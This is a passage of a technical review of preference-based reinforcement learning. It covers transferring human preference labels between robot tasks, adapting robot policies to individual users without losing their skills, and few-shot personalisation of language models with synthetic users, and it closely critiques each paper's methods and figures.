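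This design has a theoretical difficulty that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The order of the two segments in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses both the difference vector and the label. Reversing every vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, so distances alone can't separate pairs whose first segment is better from those whose second is better. The autoencoder may solve this in practice because it doesn't have to place a vector and its opposite symmetrically.

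### How well PrefO2O works

Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels on each source task and none on the target tasks. The labellers were students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation. Each of five Meta-World tasks served in turn as the target, with three of the other four as source tasks, for a total of 300 labels per target. Two target tasks in Robosuite, another robot-arm simulator, and one with a simulated walker had two source tasks each.

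PrefO2O beat the other transfer methods on every task, and it also beat a vision-language model that labelled the clips. It matched and sometimes exceeded agents trained on the true reward or on scripted target labels. Those agents started from scratch, while PrefO2O started with a trained encoder and reward model, so its pseudo-labels may not have been as good as real ones. Starting an agent with true labels from the same encoder and reward model would have separated the effect of pretraining from the effect of label quality.

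Its pseudo-labels were also the most accurate on all three benchmarks. When the source and target tasks used different simulated robots, its performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that PEARL's label accuracy fell to a small fraction of its earlier level. Taken literally, that would be far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of its labels would have been backwards. The paper describes the same collapse for the vision-language model, which is puzzling because that method uses no source tasks, so changing the source robot shouldn't affect it.

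The comparison with PEARL is also not fully direct. Wang and colleagues moved PEARL from stored recordings to their own online loop and padded the shorter inputs with zeros. The padding doesn't change Euclidean distances, so it should do little harm to the matching. The online loop could do more harm, because PEARL depends on finding a good cluster and a bad one, and an untrained robot produces mostly bad behaviour. The original version had recordings from agents that had already learned the task.

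After training in simulation, PrefO2O's policies stacked cubes with a real Kinova arm in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. The modified PEARL succeeded in 2 stacking trials and 1 container trial.

On four Meta-World targets, several versions that used one source task came close to the result with three, although some sources worked much better than others. A user with only one labelled task could therefore do well, but would not know in advance whether that task was a suitable source.

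Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, on four target tasks:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Learned space (encoder and autoencoder) | Slower learning, lower final performance and more variation; the most consistent loss |
| Autoencoder, or joint training of the three networks | A smaller but clear loss |
| Reward prior | Slow start, with later recovery on several tasks |
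| Confidence weights, or the gradual introduction of unfamiliar pairs | Little effect on two Meta-World tasks, more on cube stacking and walking |

These results support matching pairs in a learned space. They also show that the labelling still matters after the early advantage from the reward prior, since agents without the prior often caught up.

It is less clear which preferences carried over. Wang and colleagues measured how three qualities changed along the direction that separates preferred from rejected segments. The strongest trend was in how much closer the gripper got to the object, followed by the directness of its path and then smoothness. Getting to the object helps with nearly any manipulation task, and Hejna and Sadigh's meta-trained reward had learned something similar.

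The scores measure only whether the robot completed the task or, for the walker, how much reward it earned. The checks on pseudo-labels also used the simulator's reward. The experiments are therefore good evidence that old labels can help a robot complete a related task, but they do not test whether a person's preference for slow or gentle movement carries over.

### Similar motions, opposite preferences

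PEARL and PrefO2O both assume that behaviours in corresponding positions deserve the same label. Opening and closing the same drawer are a hard case for this assumption, because the arm makes similar movements near the same handle in both tasks but the preferred outcomes are opposite.

Suppose the source task is to open a drawer, and three clips end with the drawer 0, 5 and 15 cm open. People prefer the wider openings. The target task is to close the drawer, and its three unlabelled clips end at the same positions. The distances between clips are identical in the two sets, so matching each clip to the one with the same opening gives a perfect fit. All three pairwise labels copied from the source task are wrong, because each ranks the more open drawer higher.

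If the closing clips instead end at 15, 10 and 0 cm, the distances are again 5, 10 and 15. But the perfect match now links the fully open source clip to the fully closed target clip, and all three labels are right. The two versions have the same goal and differ only in their recordings.

The safeguards don't help when the match is perfect but gives the wrong labels. PEARL's reward model can tolerate scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues tested by reversing up to 30% of scripted labels at random, but it has nothing correct to learn from if every label is backwards. PrefO2O's confidence weights would probably be high, since the source pairs could agree in the vote and the target pairs would look very familiar. Its reward prior would also favour opening the drawer.

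Transferring preferences about how a task is done can fail in the same way. The cautious and impatient users of the feeding robot preferred opposite clips from the same pair. If the source labels come from a cautious user, there is no way to tell from unlabelled recordings that the next user is impatient.

Neither team tested two opposite tasks with the same object. But in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) observed this kind of reversal when they used Gromov–Wasserstein matching for imitation. They rewarded a simulated two-legged walker for matching the distances within a recording of a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to run forwards or backwards. Their theory predicts this, because the method can recover the right behaviour only up to changes that preserve distances, such as reflections. They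 dealt with this by training with several seeds, but someone still has to choose the walker that runs the right way.

A few human comparisons on the target task could show whether the match is the right way round or reversed. Suppose 75% of the pseudo-labels are correct in the first case and 25% in the second. If a person judges ten randomly chosen target pairs, the chance that most of the answers agree with the pseudo-labels is about 92% in the first case and about 2% in the second. Liu and colleagues combined 5 to 20 scripted target labels with pseudo-labels, for 100 labels in all. On Window Open, even the mix with five target labels outperformed an ordinary reward model trained on 100 target labels. However, they used the target labels as extra training data, not to check the match.

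Huang and Hsieh (2024), in *Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for RL via Preference Consistency*, use preferences to find the correspondence between domains. They point out that without supervision, several ways of translating between two domains can fit the data equally well. They propose that a translation should preserve preferences, so that if one behaviour is better than another in one domain, its counterpart is better in the other. For example, a preference for an open drawer over a closed one would rule out a translation that swaps the two.

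The method trains a state decoder with this rule and uses it to choose actions by planning ahead. In simulated locomotion and manipulation, it transferred knowledge more effectively than existing methods and needed less data. However, the matching uses preference feedback, so the target task now needs at least some of it.

Besides preferences, other easily collected information can help. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, reduced severe misalignments by using the order of events in time and rough descriptions of matching situations. Time order would help with the drawer only if the recordings showed deliberate attempts to close it, since a recording of someone opening it would show the drawer moving in the wrong direction.

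### Transferring the name of a style

A method can avoid the problem of opposite preferences by transferring the name of a behaviour instead of a judgement about which behaviour is better. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) labels demonstrations with phrases such as "grasp low" and "grasp high", and which one is better depends on what the user asks for. Like preference transfer, the method carries human labels over to an unlabelled task, but it learns by imitation and has no reward model, so it isn't strictly preference-based reinforcement learning.

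Hong and colleagues first train a vision-language-action model on the labelled source tasks, where it learns to act in a requested style and to recognise the style in a short clip. They then freeze the recogniser and run it on demonstrations of the target task. They add each predicted label to that demonstration's written instruction and fine-tune the policy on these labelled demonstrations. The user can then ask for either style on the target task.

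The simulated experiments covered five choices of style, each with eight source tasks and one target task. Every source task had 100 labelled demonstrations of each style, for a total of 1,600 per choice. Each target task had 100 unlabelled demonstrations, half in each style. The last two columns of the table show how often the robot followed the user's request.

| Choice of style | Correct labels from the recogniser | Without target labels | With the recogniser's labels |
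|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | 100% | 59% | 90% |
| Release low or high | 100% | 53% | 81% |
| Pass near or far from an obstacle | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| Grasp from the side or top | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Place in the centre or corner | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

The average gain was 24.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives the final figure as 84.8%, but the five results average 83.8%.) Task success hardly changed, at 88.0% without target labels and 89.2% with the recogniser's labels. The recogniser's accuracy is far higher than PEARL's 74.9%, but its task was easier because it only had to identify which of two visible styles a clip showed.

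On a real robot, labels for passing near or far from an obstacle transferred from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and labels for direct and bank shots transferred from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 without target labels.

Further tests on two of the choices show why the labels matter. All the policies below start from the same model, which was trained on the source tasks to carry out and recognise styles.

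| Further training on the target task | Followed placement request | Followed grasp-height request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 88% |
| 100 demonstrations without labels | 52% | 50% |
| 100 demonstrations with shuffled labels | 50% | 55% |
| 100 demonstrations with the recogniser's labels | 83% | 90% |
| 10 demonstrations with true labels | 75% | 86% |
| 100 demonstrations with true labels | 98% | 96% |

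The source model already responded to style requests on the new task but completed the task less often. Fine-tuning with the recogniser's labels preserved that response, while fine-tuning without labels removed it almost entirely, as one would expect when the same instruction accompanies demonstrations of both styles.

The recogniser labelled every grasp-height demonstration correctly, so its labels and the true labels gave identical training data. The policy trained with the recogniser's labels still finished six points behind the one trained with true labels. This gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs, and other gaps of about six points in these tests may too. For placement, where one of the recogniser's labels in ten was wrong, the gap was 15 points.

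With this method, users can ask only for styles named in the source labels, and the experiments tested only one or two binary choices at a time. The target demonstrations must also include both styles, because the recogniser only labels demonstrations and can't create a missing style, such as a low grasp.

This second requirement limits how much work the method saves. Someone who deliberately records 50 low grasps and 50 high ones knows which is which and could label them at the time. Even sorting the 100 clips into two groups afterwards would take much less time than recording them. The method would save more work on a large archive of old demonstrations whose styles vary by accident, though, unlike in the experiments, the styles might not be evenly balanced.

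## Adapting a robot to one person without losing its original skill

A feeding robot may deliver food reliably but move too fast for one particular person. After adaptation, the robot should follow that person's preferences more closely and still deliver food about as reliably as before.

Writing the preference into the instruction isn't enough for current robot models. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark in which tasks come with stated preferences, such as keeping away from an object or picking up a mug by its handle. The strongest of the six models they tested finished 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion, but scored 24.4% for following the preference. It finished all the tasks with a preference about technique, but scored 25% for following it. A successful attempt earns 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, so the model would get these scores if every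 success earned 1/4.

### How training on preferences can erase a skill

The obvious remedy is to fit a reward model to the person's comparisons and continue training the policy on it. Wang and colleagues call this preference fine-tuning in their 2024 paper, the source of the feeding example. The difficulty is that the comparisons may contain no information about the task. Suppose both clips show successful feeding, and write each clip's total reward as $S$ for the success plus $m$ for the manner. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference,

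$$(S + m(A)) - (S + m(B)) = m(A) - m(B),$$

and $S$ cancels. The reward model can fit every answer perfectly while giving success no value at all.

The policy may then find a behavior that scores better than feeding the person. In the earlier example, the slow clip's weighted penalties for the cautious user totaled 6, with 4 from distance and 2 from speed. An arm that stops well short of the mouth might have a distance penalty of 5.5 and no speed penalty, which is a lower total. A policy trained on these penalties alone should stop there, leaving the person without food. A real user would reject a clip of this behavior, but only if it appeared in a comparison.

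Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, address this risk with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. They fine-tune policies that learned from human demonstrations, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between camera images. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which must be a misprint, since it would reward moving away.) In tests on pushing and stacking, Chen and colleagues found that the penalty helped the robot keep its original abilities.

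A small $\alpha$ can make the robot lose its original skill. Suppose the old policy feeds the person on 99% of attempts, for a reward of −6, and stops short on 1%, for a reward of −5.5. The best new policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It still feeds the person 97% of the time with $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 40% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$. However, a large $\alpha$ also limits the changes in manner that the person asked for.

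Some evidence suggests that distance from the old policy is the right thing to control. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared many fine-tuned language models and simulated robot policies, and found that KL divergence from the original predicted forgetting well across training methods. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, even without an explicit penalty on divergence. But its reward was success at the new task, which does not itself limit how far a robot's policy moves from the original.

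Restricting change can also prevent useful learning. Hu and colleagues found that their robot models forgot almost nothing under plain reinforcement learning. They also tried a method that discourages changes to weights important for earlier tasks. On one set of tasks, this method reduced final success from 81% to 66% without reducing forgetting. Their rewards were for task success too.

A more direct safeguard is to keep the original reward. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy on a hand-written reward, then learn people's preferences as a second objective. They look for policies that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on the other. This works only if the hand-written reward is still available.

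### PbARL: adjusting the actions of a frozen policy

Wang and colleagues' own method, PbARL (preference-based action representation learning), leaves the trained policy unchanged and alters its actions afterwards. They chose this design partly to avoid meta-training and stored source data. It has six steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the person's comparisons.
2. Run the original policy and record each state, the policy's probabilities for different actions, and the next state.
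3. For each recorded state, draw ten actions and rank them from most to least probable.
4. Pass each action through an action encoder. This network compresses the action into a short code, taking the state into account, and rebuilds an adjusted action from the code.
5. Score the adjusted actions with the reward model and rank them again, best first.
6. Train the encoder on four losses. The policy and the reward model stay fixed.

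Write $a_i$ for the policy's $i$th most probable action, $\bar a_i$ for its adjusted version, and $\bar a_i^{\,r}$ for the adjusted action that the reward model ranks $i$th. The **preference loss** brings the two rankings into agreement:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(-\|\bar a_i - \bar a_i^{\,r}\|^2/\tau)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(-\|\bar a_i - \bar a_j^{\,r}\|^2/\tau)},$$

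where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near actions from distant ones. It is low when actions at the same place in both rankings are close together and actions at different places are far apart.

Suppose each action is a single speed and $\tau = 1$. The policy's most probable speed is 0.9, followed by 0.5 and 0.2, and a cautious user's reward model ranks them in the opposite order, which gives a loss of 0.24. If the encoder changes the policy's first choice to 0.2 and its third to 0.9, the rankings agree, the loss falls to −0.24, and the robot's most probable speed becomes 0.2.

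The **reconstruction loss** is meant to keep the adjusted actions near the originals. With $d_i = \|a_i - \bar a_i\|^2$, it is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(d_i + \max(0,\, \epsilon - d_i)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the larger of $d_i$ and $\epsilon$, and Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1. Changes with a squared distance below 1, such as the move from 0.9 to 0.2 (0.49), therefore do not increase the loss. If the software matches the printed formula, this loss penalizes only large changes, and more of the protection must come from elsewhere.

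One likely source is the **dynamics loss**. A small extra network predicts the next recorded state from the current state and the adjusted version of the policy's original action, and the loss is the squared error of this prediction. The adjusted action must therefore retain information about what the original action did. The **regularisation loss** is a KL term that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, as is usual for a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of network used here.

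The total is a weighted sum, and for feeding the weights are 1 for reconstruction, 1.5 for preference, 0.1 for regularisation and 1 for dynamics. Wang and colleagues lowered the preference weight to 1 for a harder task, so someone may have to adjust the weights for each new task.

After training, the prediction network is no longer needed. The policy proposes an action, and the encoder and its decoder adjust it. Removing the encoder restores the robot's original behavior exactly, which helps if the adjustment turns out badly. But the encoder trained only on states that the original policy reached, and the adjusted actions may lead the robot to other states.

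### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues used three Assistive Gym tasks: feeding, giving a drink, and scratching an itch. In addition to the cautious and impatient users, they included a neutral one who weighed all six penalties equally. A scripted labeller answered 5,000 comparisons for each combination of task and user, and every policy was tested on 500 new scenarios.

| Task | User | Original policy | PbARL | Preference fine-tuning |
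|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Neutral | 92% | 88% | 73% |
| Feeding | Cautious | 90% | 83% | 69% |
| Feeding | Impatient | 89% | 84% | 75% |
| Drinking | Neutral | 79% | 74% | 63% |
| Drinking | Cautious | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| Drinking | Impatient | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Scratching | Neutral | 71% | 67% | 55% |
| Scratching | Cautious | 74% | 69% | 56% |
| Scratching | Impatient | 74% | 70% | 52% |

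On average, success rates fell by 5 percentage points with PbARL and 17 with preference fine-tuning. The original policy ignores who the user is, yet its results vary by up to three points between users, so differences of that size are probably noise, but the 12-point gap between the two methods is much larger.

PbARL also had the higher preference score in eight of the nine settings. For the neutral user's feeding task, the score rose from 11.2 to 50.7, compared with 45.6 for preference fine-tuning. However, this score comes from the same learned reward model that guided training, so a method that exploited the model's mistakes would score well. Measuring the users' true penalties, which the simulator could have calculated, would have been a much better test.

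The baseline, preference fine-tuning, was also rather weak. It continued ordinary reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps using only the preference reward. Wang and colleagues modelled it on the fine-tuning of language models, which normally includes a KL penalty, but they mention no such penalty. A policy trained with a KL penalty, or with the task reward added back, might have kept much more of its skill. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning without such safeguards damages the robot's abilities, but weaker evidence that the action encoder is the best way to prevent this.

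Using ten actions per state gave 88% success on the neutral user's feeding task, compared with 80% for one action and 84% for twenty. The one-action version must have used a different preference loss, because the printed formula divides by zero when there is only one action.

### Eight people and a real feeding arm

Wang and colleagues tested feeding with eight people, with an average age of 28. Each person compared ten pairs of movements by a real Kinova arm and another 190 pairs on video. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each person's 200 answers and trained the personalized policies in simulation. Participants then tried the original policy and the policies trained with preference fine-tuning and PbARL, three times each in random order, and rated them from 1 to 5.

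Users rated PbARL significantly higher than both alternatives on personalisation and overall satisfaction. Preference fine-tuning beat the original policy on personalisation but not on satisfaction. For example, it slowed the arm for cautious users but sometimes left the spoon too far from the mouth, a failure similar to the one in the parked arm example.

These ratings don't depend on the learned reward model, so they partly address the objection to the simulated scores. They also show that 200 comparisons, 1/25 as many as in simulation, can produce a difference that people notice. But eight people is a very small group, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as needing help to eat. The statistical tests also treated the ratings of different methods as if they came from separate groups of people.

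PbARL also needs a policy already trained for the same task, since it adjusts a skill and cannot teach a new one.

### Forgetting in the reward model

A robot can also lose its skill because its reward model forgets the task. In *FLoRA*, Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. They took a reward model trained to reward closing a drawer and fine-tuned all its weights on 200 scripted comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. The updated model gave high rewards only in a narrow region. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side but might push against the table instead of the drawer. Neither freezing the old policy nor training a new one would repair such a reward model.

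The scripted labeller chose between clips using the sum of the original task reward and the style reward, so the labels contained information about the task. The model still lost what it had learned about the task, because a few hundred comparisons cover only a small part of the robot's possible behaviour.

FLoRA freezes the original reward model and adds a low-rank correction to its hidden layers, using the LoRA technique that Hu and colleagues applied to policies. If $W_0$ is a layer's original weight matrix, the adapted layer uses

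$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The experiments used $r = 16$. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its correction has only $16 \times (256 + 256) = 8{,}192$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

Having fewer adjustable weights makes it harder to overfit a small set of answers, but the correction can still change the old reward because it affects every input. Marta and colleagues measured how far the drawer reward had moved, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The distance was 0.216 with the correction and 0.327 with ordinary fine-tuning, a reduction of about a third.

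They tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks with two label budgets each:

| Tasks | Comparisons for the original reward | Comparisons for the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 500 | 20 or 50 |
| Two-legged and four-legged walking | 500 | 50 or 100 |
| Drawer closing | 5,000 | 200 or 400 |
| Button pressing, with and without a wall | 20,000 | 200 or 400 |

FLoRA earned more of the original reward than ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 settings, and more of the style reward in eight. Three of the four exceptions used the smaller budget. FLoRA sometimes preserves the original skill but learns the new preference less well than fine-tuning does. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, for instance, it scored 3,576 on the original reward, compared with 2,971 for fine-tuning, but −94 on style, compared with −18.

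The original comparisons were less useful than one might expect. Another baseline fine-tuned the whole reward model on them together with the new ones. It did better than FLoRA on style in seven settings but worse on the original reward in 11. A laboratory that kept its reward model can therefore still adapt it after losing the original comparisons.

Marta and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for two real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, had to follow a person while staying on one side, and a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly. A scripted labeller answered 100 comparisons for Spot and 200 for the arm. SURF, the other method in the table, adds pseudo-labels for pairs where the reward model's predictions are already confident.

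| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot reached its goal (20 trials) | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Spot nearly hit the person | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Spot's average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |
| Drawer movement (6 trials) | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Arm speed | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

The success rates of 65% for FLoRA and 10% for ordinary fine-tuning exaggerate the difference between them. Success meant getting within 0.5 metres of the goal, and the two robots' average distances from it differed by only 2 cm, so many of the fine-tuned robot's failures were probably near misses. The drawer result is clearer because the fine-tuned arm hardly moved the drawer. No method closed it fully, which Marta and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulated and real springs.

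FLoRA reduces labelling but not policy training. In these experiments every policy was trained from scratch, and each real-robot policy took a million simulated steps to train, although the method can start from a trained policy. The strength of the correction is adjustable, and in the cheetah task a stronger correction produced more of the new style and less of the original reward.

### Fine-tuning a policy towards safety

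*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy directly, without a reward model. The goal is to make a capable policy safer, for example by keeping a running robot below a speed limit. Safety is a shared requirement rather than one person's preference, but the problem is similar because the robot must change how it acts and still do its job.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for language models that trains on preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the original policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compares how much the new policy $\pi$ has raised or lowered the probabilities of two actions:

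$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}.$$

Here $a^+$ is the preferred action in state $s$ and $a^-$ is the rejected one. The preference loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The two policies are identical at the start, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ is 1.39 and, with $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22.

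Recordings rarely contain a safe and an unsafe action in exactly the same state, so PREFINE takes one action from a recording and draws the other from the current policy. The recorded action counts as preferred if the recording is safe and as rejected if it is unsafe. Some of these labels must be wrong, since the policy's own action may be safe too. The loss also includes a term for imitating the safe recordings, to steady the training.

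Each task used 100 safe recordings with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones. Verma and colleagues sorted them by the simulator's known costs, so no people gave preferences. On 12 simulated tasks, the average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Only one task stayed above the limit.

Average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, although the paper describes the original performance as maintained. Only the simulated ant avoided a loss, keeping its full reward of 0.93, while the reward for a rolling ball dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. Some loss may be unavoidable when a robot is rewarded for moving fast but incurs a cost for moving too fast.

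Removing the imitation term made the policies even safer, but their rewards collapsed early in training, so comparing them with the frozen copy was not enough alone to preserve the skill. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the rejected action loses probability faster. The imitation term directly raises the probability of actions known to work.

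Using PREFINE for a personal preference would require recordings of the task done well and in the way the person likes. If 120 old recordings already included that style, someone could sort them fairly quickly. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to make new ones.

### What each method keeps fixed

| Method | Policy | Reward | Main protection for the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | Changes | New, from preferences alone | The starting weights |
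| FDPP, Chen and colleagues | Changes | New, from preferences alone | A penalty for leaving the old policy |
| PbARL, Wang and colleagues | Frozen, with adjusted actions | New, from preferences alone | The old policy still proposes every action |
| FLoRA, Marta and colleagues | Trained again | Original kept, with a small correction | The original reward |
| PREFINE, Verma and colleagues | Changes, with a frozen copy for comparison | None | Imitation of good recordings |

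The best choice depends on how much the preferred behaviour differs from the original. PbARL suits small changes such as slower or gentler movements, because it starts with what the old policy would have done. If a person wants the spoon to approach from the other side, the robot may need a new route, and FLoRA's retrained policy has more freedom to find one. But FLoRA needs a simulator and much more policy training for each person.

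Another option is to keep training the robot on its original tasks while it learns a person's preferences. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a robot model on ordinary demonstrations and then on demonstrations of preferences, after which it completed only 52% of ordinary tasks. Training on both kinds together raised this to 91%, but success on tasks with motion preferences was 67%, compared with 90% after training on preferences alone. Even the preference-only model succeeded only 37% of the time across all the preference types when the objects were in an unfamiliar layout, so learned preferences may not carry over to new surroundings.

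All these methods can produce a separate policy for every user, and someone has to check that each one is safe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes learning a small set of policies for groups of similar users instead. This leaves fewer policies to check, and pooling labels within a group makes up for sparse or inconsistent labels from any one person. A user whose preferences match none of the groups would still get a policy that suits them poorly.

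## Few-shot personalisation of language models

Two people who ask for a weekend plan may want different answers, such as a museum for one and a bar crawl for the other. A reward model trained on both people's comparisons together gives the two suggestions about the same reward, which suits neither person. Few-shot personalisation instead treats each person as a task. Developers meta-train a reward model on comparisons from many people, then adapt it to a new person using a few comparisons from that person.

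Personalising a language model avoids some of the difficulties of robotics. All users read and write the same language, so there are no mismatched sensors or joints. The base model already gives competent answers, so the comparisons only have to convey a person's taste, much as they did with the trained feeding policy. The model can also write a new answer immediately, without physical trials or practice in a simulator.

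Meta-training is harder to arrange for language models than for simulated robots, because nobody can write down a real person's reward function for weekend plans the way a simulator's designer can specify one for labelling robot clips.

### Reading preferences from the prompt

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, put the new person's comparisons in the model's prompt. The prompt lists several earlier questions, each with the answer the person preferred and the one they rejected, and ends with the new question. As with Dong and colleagues' transformer, the weights stay fixed during adaptation, so the model has to learn in advance how to use such examples. Each round of meta-training has three steps:

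1. Pick a user and draw a few of their comparisons to use as examples.
2. Draw another comparison from the same user and place its question after the examples.
3. Update the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The loss in step 3 is $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is PREFINE's $\Delta$ computed over whole answers instead of actions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 25 at the start of training, when $h = 0$, to zero at $h = 5$, then rises. Minimising it therefore does not keep widening the gap. Bai and colleagues' correction for doubtful labels has the same effect.

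Eight comparisons can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so the model must infer the rest of a user's preferences from what it has learned about which preferences tend to occur together.

In an optional step, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer the question. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding descriptions that are close in meaning to the user's true description, so they need a true description of every training user. *POPI* (2025) also summarises a user's preferences in a short text, which it can pass to a separate model that needs no further training.

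### Synthetic users in place of human labellers

Singh and colleagues had language models invent the training users and label their comparisons. Each synthetic user works like a scripted labeller, with a written description in place of a reward function. The largest of their three domains, Roleplay, covers general questions and has 1,500 users. They built it as follows:

1. Write 30 personas for each combination of age, gender and location.
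2. Write some questions that anyone might ask and others that relate to a trait, such as questions about retirement for older people.
3. List several viewpoints on each question, and have a mixture of models write an answer from each viewpoint.
4. Ask a model such as GPT-4o which of two answers the persona would prefer. If the description doesn't settle it, the model picks one at random and adds a matching detail to the description.
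5. Label the comparisons again using the finished descriptions. Show each pair in both orders, and discard it if the choice changes.

Step 3 makes the answers more varied. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.71, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when a single model answered repeatedly.

Step 4 makes the users more consistent. Without it, a persona whose description doesn't mention food might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The entropy of repeated labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. For a single pair, that would be like making the same choice 97% of the time instead of 66%.

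The other two domains are simpler. In Reviews, users differ in whether they want reviews of films, books and shows to be positive or negative, and concise or verbose. In ELIX (Explain Like I'm X), they want explanations that suit their level of education. The three domains contain about 1.4 million examples, including those set aside for testing, and no person labelled any of them.

### What the 87% and 70% figures measure

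In the main tests, GPT-4o read a synthetic user's description and chose between a personalised answer and one from the unpersonalised base model, Llama 3.2 3B. A 50% win rate would mean no difference. In the table, "prompting" means giving the base model the same examples without meta-training.

| Domain | Prompting | FSPO | FSPO with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, types of user seen in training | 69.1% | 80.4% | 92.3% |
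| Reviews, new combinations such as concise and negative | 59.1% | 73.6% | 84.6% |
| ELIX, five education levels | 92.4% | 97.8% | Not reported |
| ELIX, 550 users with varied expertise | 81.4% | 91.8% | Not reported |
| Roleplay, 1,500 users | 63.2% | 82.6% | 90.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 87% is an average win rate of this kind, although its introduction says FSPO outperforms an unpersonalised model "on average by 87%", which sounds like a margin of improvement. The paper doesn't say which results went into the average. The five results in the FSPO column average 85%, while the first, third and fifth average 87%.

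Some of the gain has little to do with the individual user. On Roleplay, a model trained on all users' pooled comparisons, with no information about the individual user, won 72.4% of the time. FSPO won 65.7% of the time with one comparison from the user, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. It therefore needed more than four comparisons from a user to outperform the pooled model.

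The 70% is roughly the average of two win rates from a study with 50 real people. Each person first compared nine pairs of answers, which went into the prompt, and then judged FSPO against another model on 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the base model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the synthetic data. Singh and colleagues kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so FSPO couldn't win just by writing more.

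This is decent evidence that the training carries over to real people. But neither baseline was the pooled model that did so well with synthetic users, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from personalisation. Giving FSPO another participant's nine answers would have been a good test of this. If it still won 68% of the time, the participants' own answers would have contributed nothing.

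Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on a different method in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*. They used many users' data to try to improve a shared instruction for turning a person's history into a written persona. The new instruction was no better than the original, or than one developed with histories from the wrong people. Their method never changes the model's weights, so their result doesn't refute FSPO, but it shows that a method can look like meta-learning without learning anything about how to adapt.

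### What synthetic users assume about real ones

Synthetic users are more consistent than people, and a written description determines nearly everything they prefer. Their preferences must also go together in realistic ways, because FSPO has to infer from someone's preference for a quiet birthday that they might enjoy photography. Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices in step 4 let personas go beyond a language model's stereotypes. They probably do, but they can also create combinations that few real people have, and remove connections between preferences that would have helped FSPO infer one from another.

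Besides the human study, the FSPO paper reports a test on PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of chatbot answers. FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of the choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. However, the paper gives few details of this test and does not state that the model was trained only on synthetic users.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated people more directly. After two years, 530 PRISM participants returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted an AI to behave.

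| Who chose | Same favourite model as the participant |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
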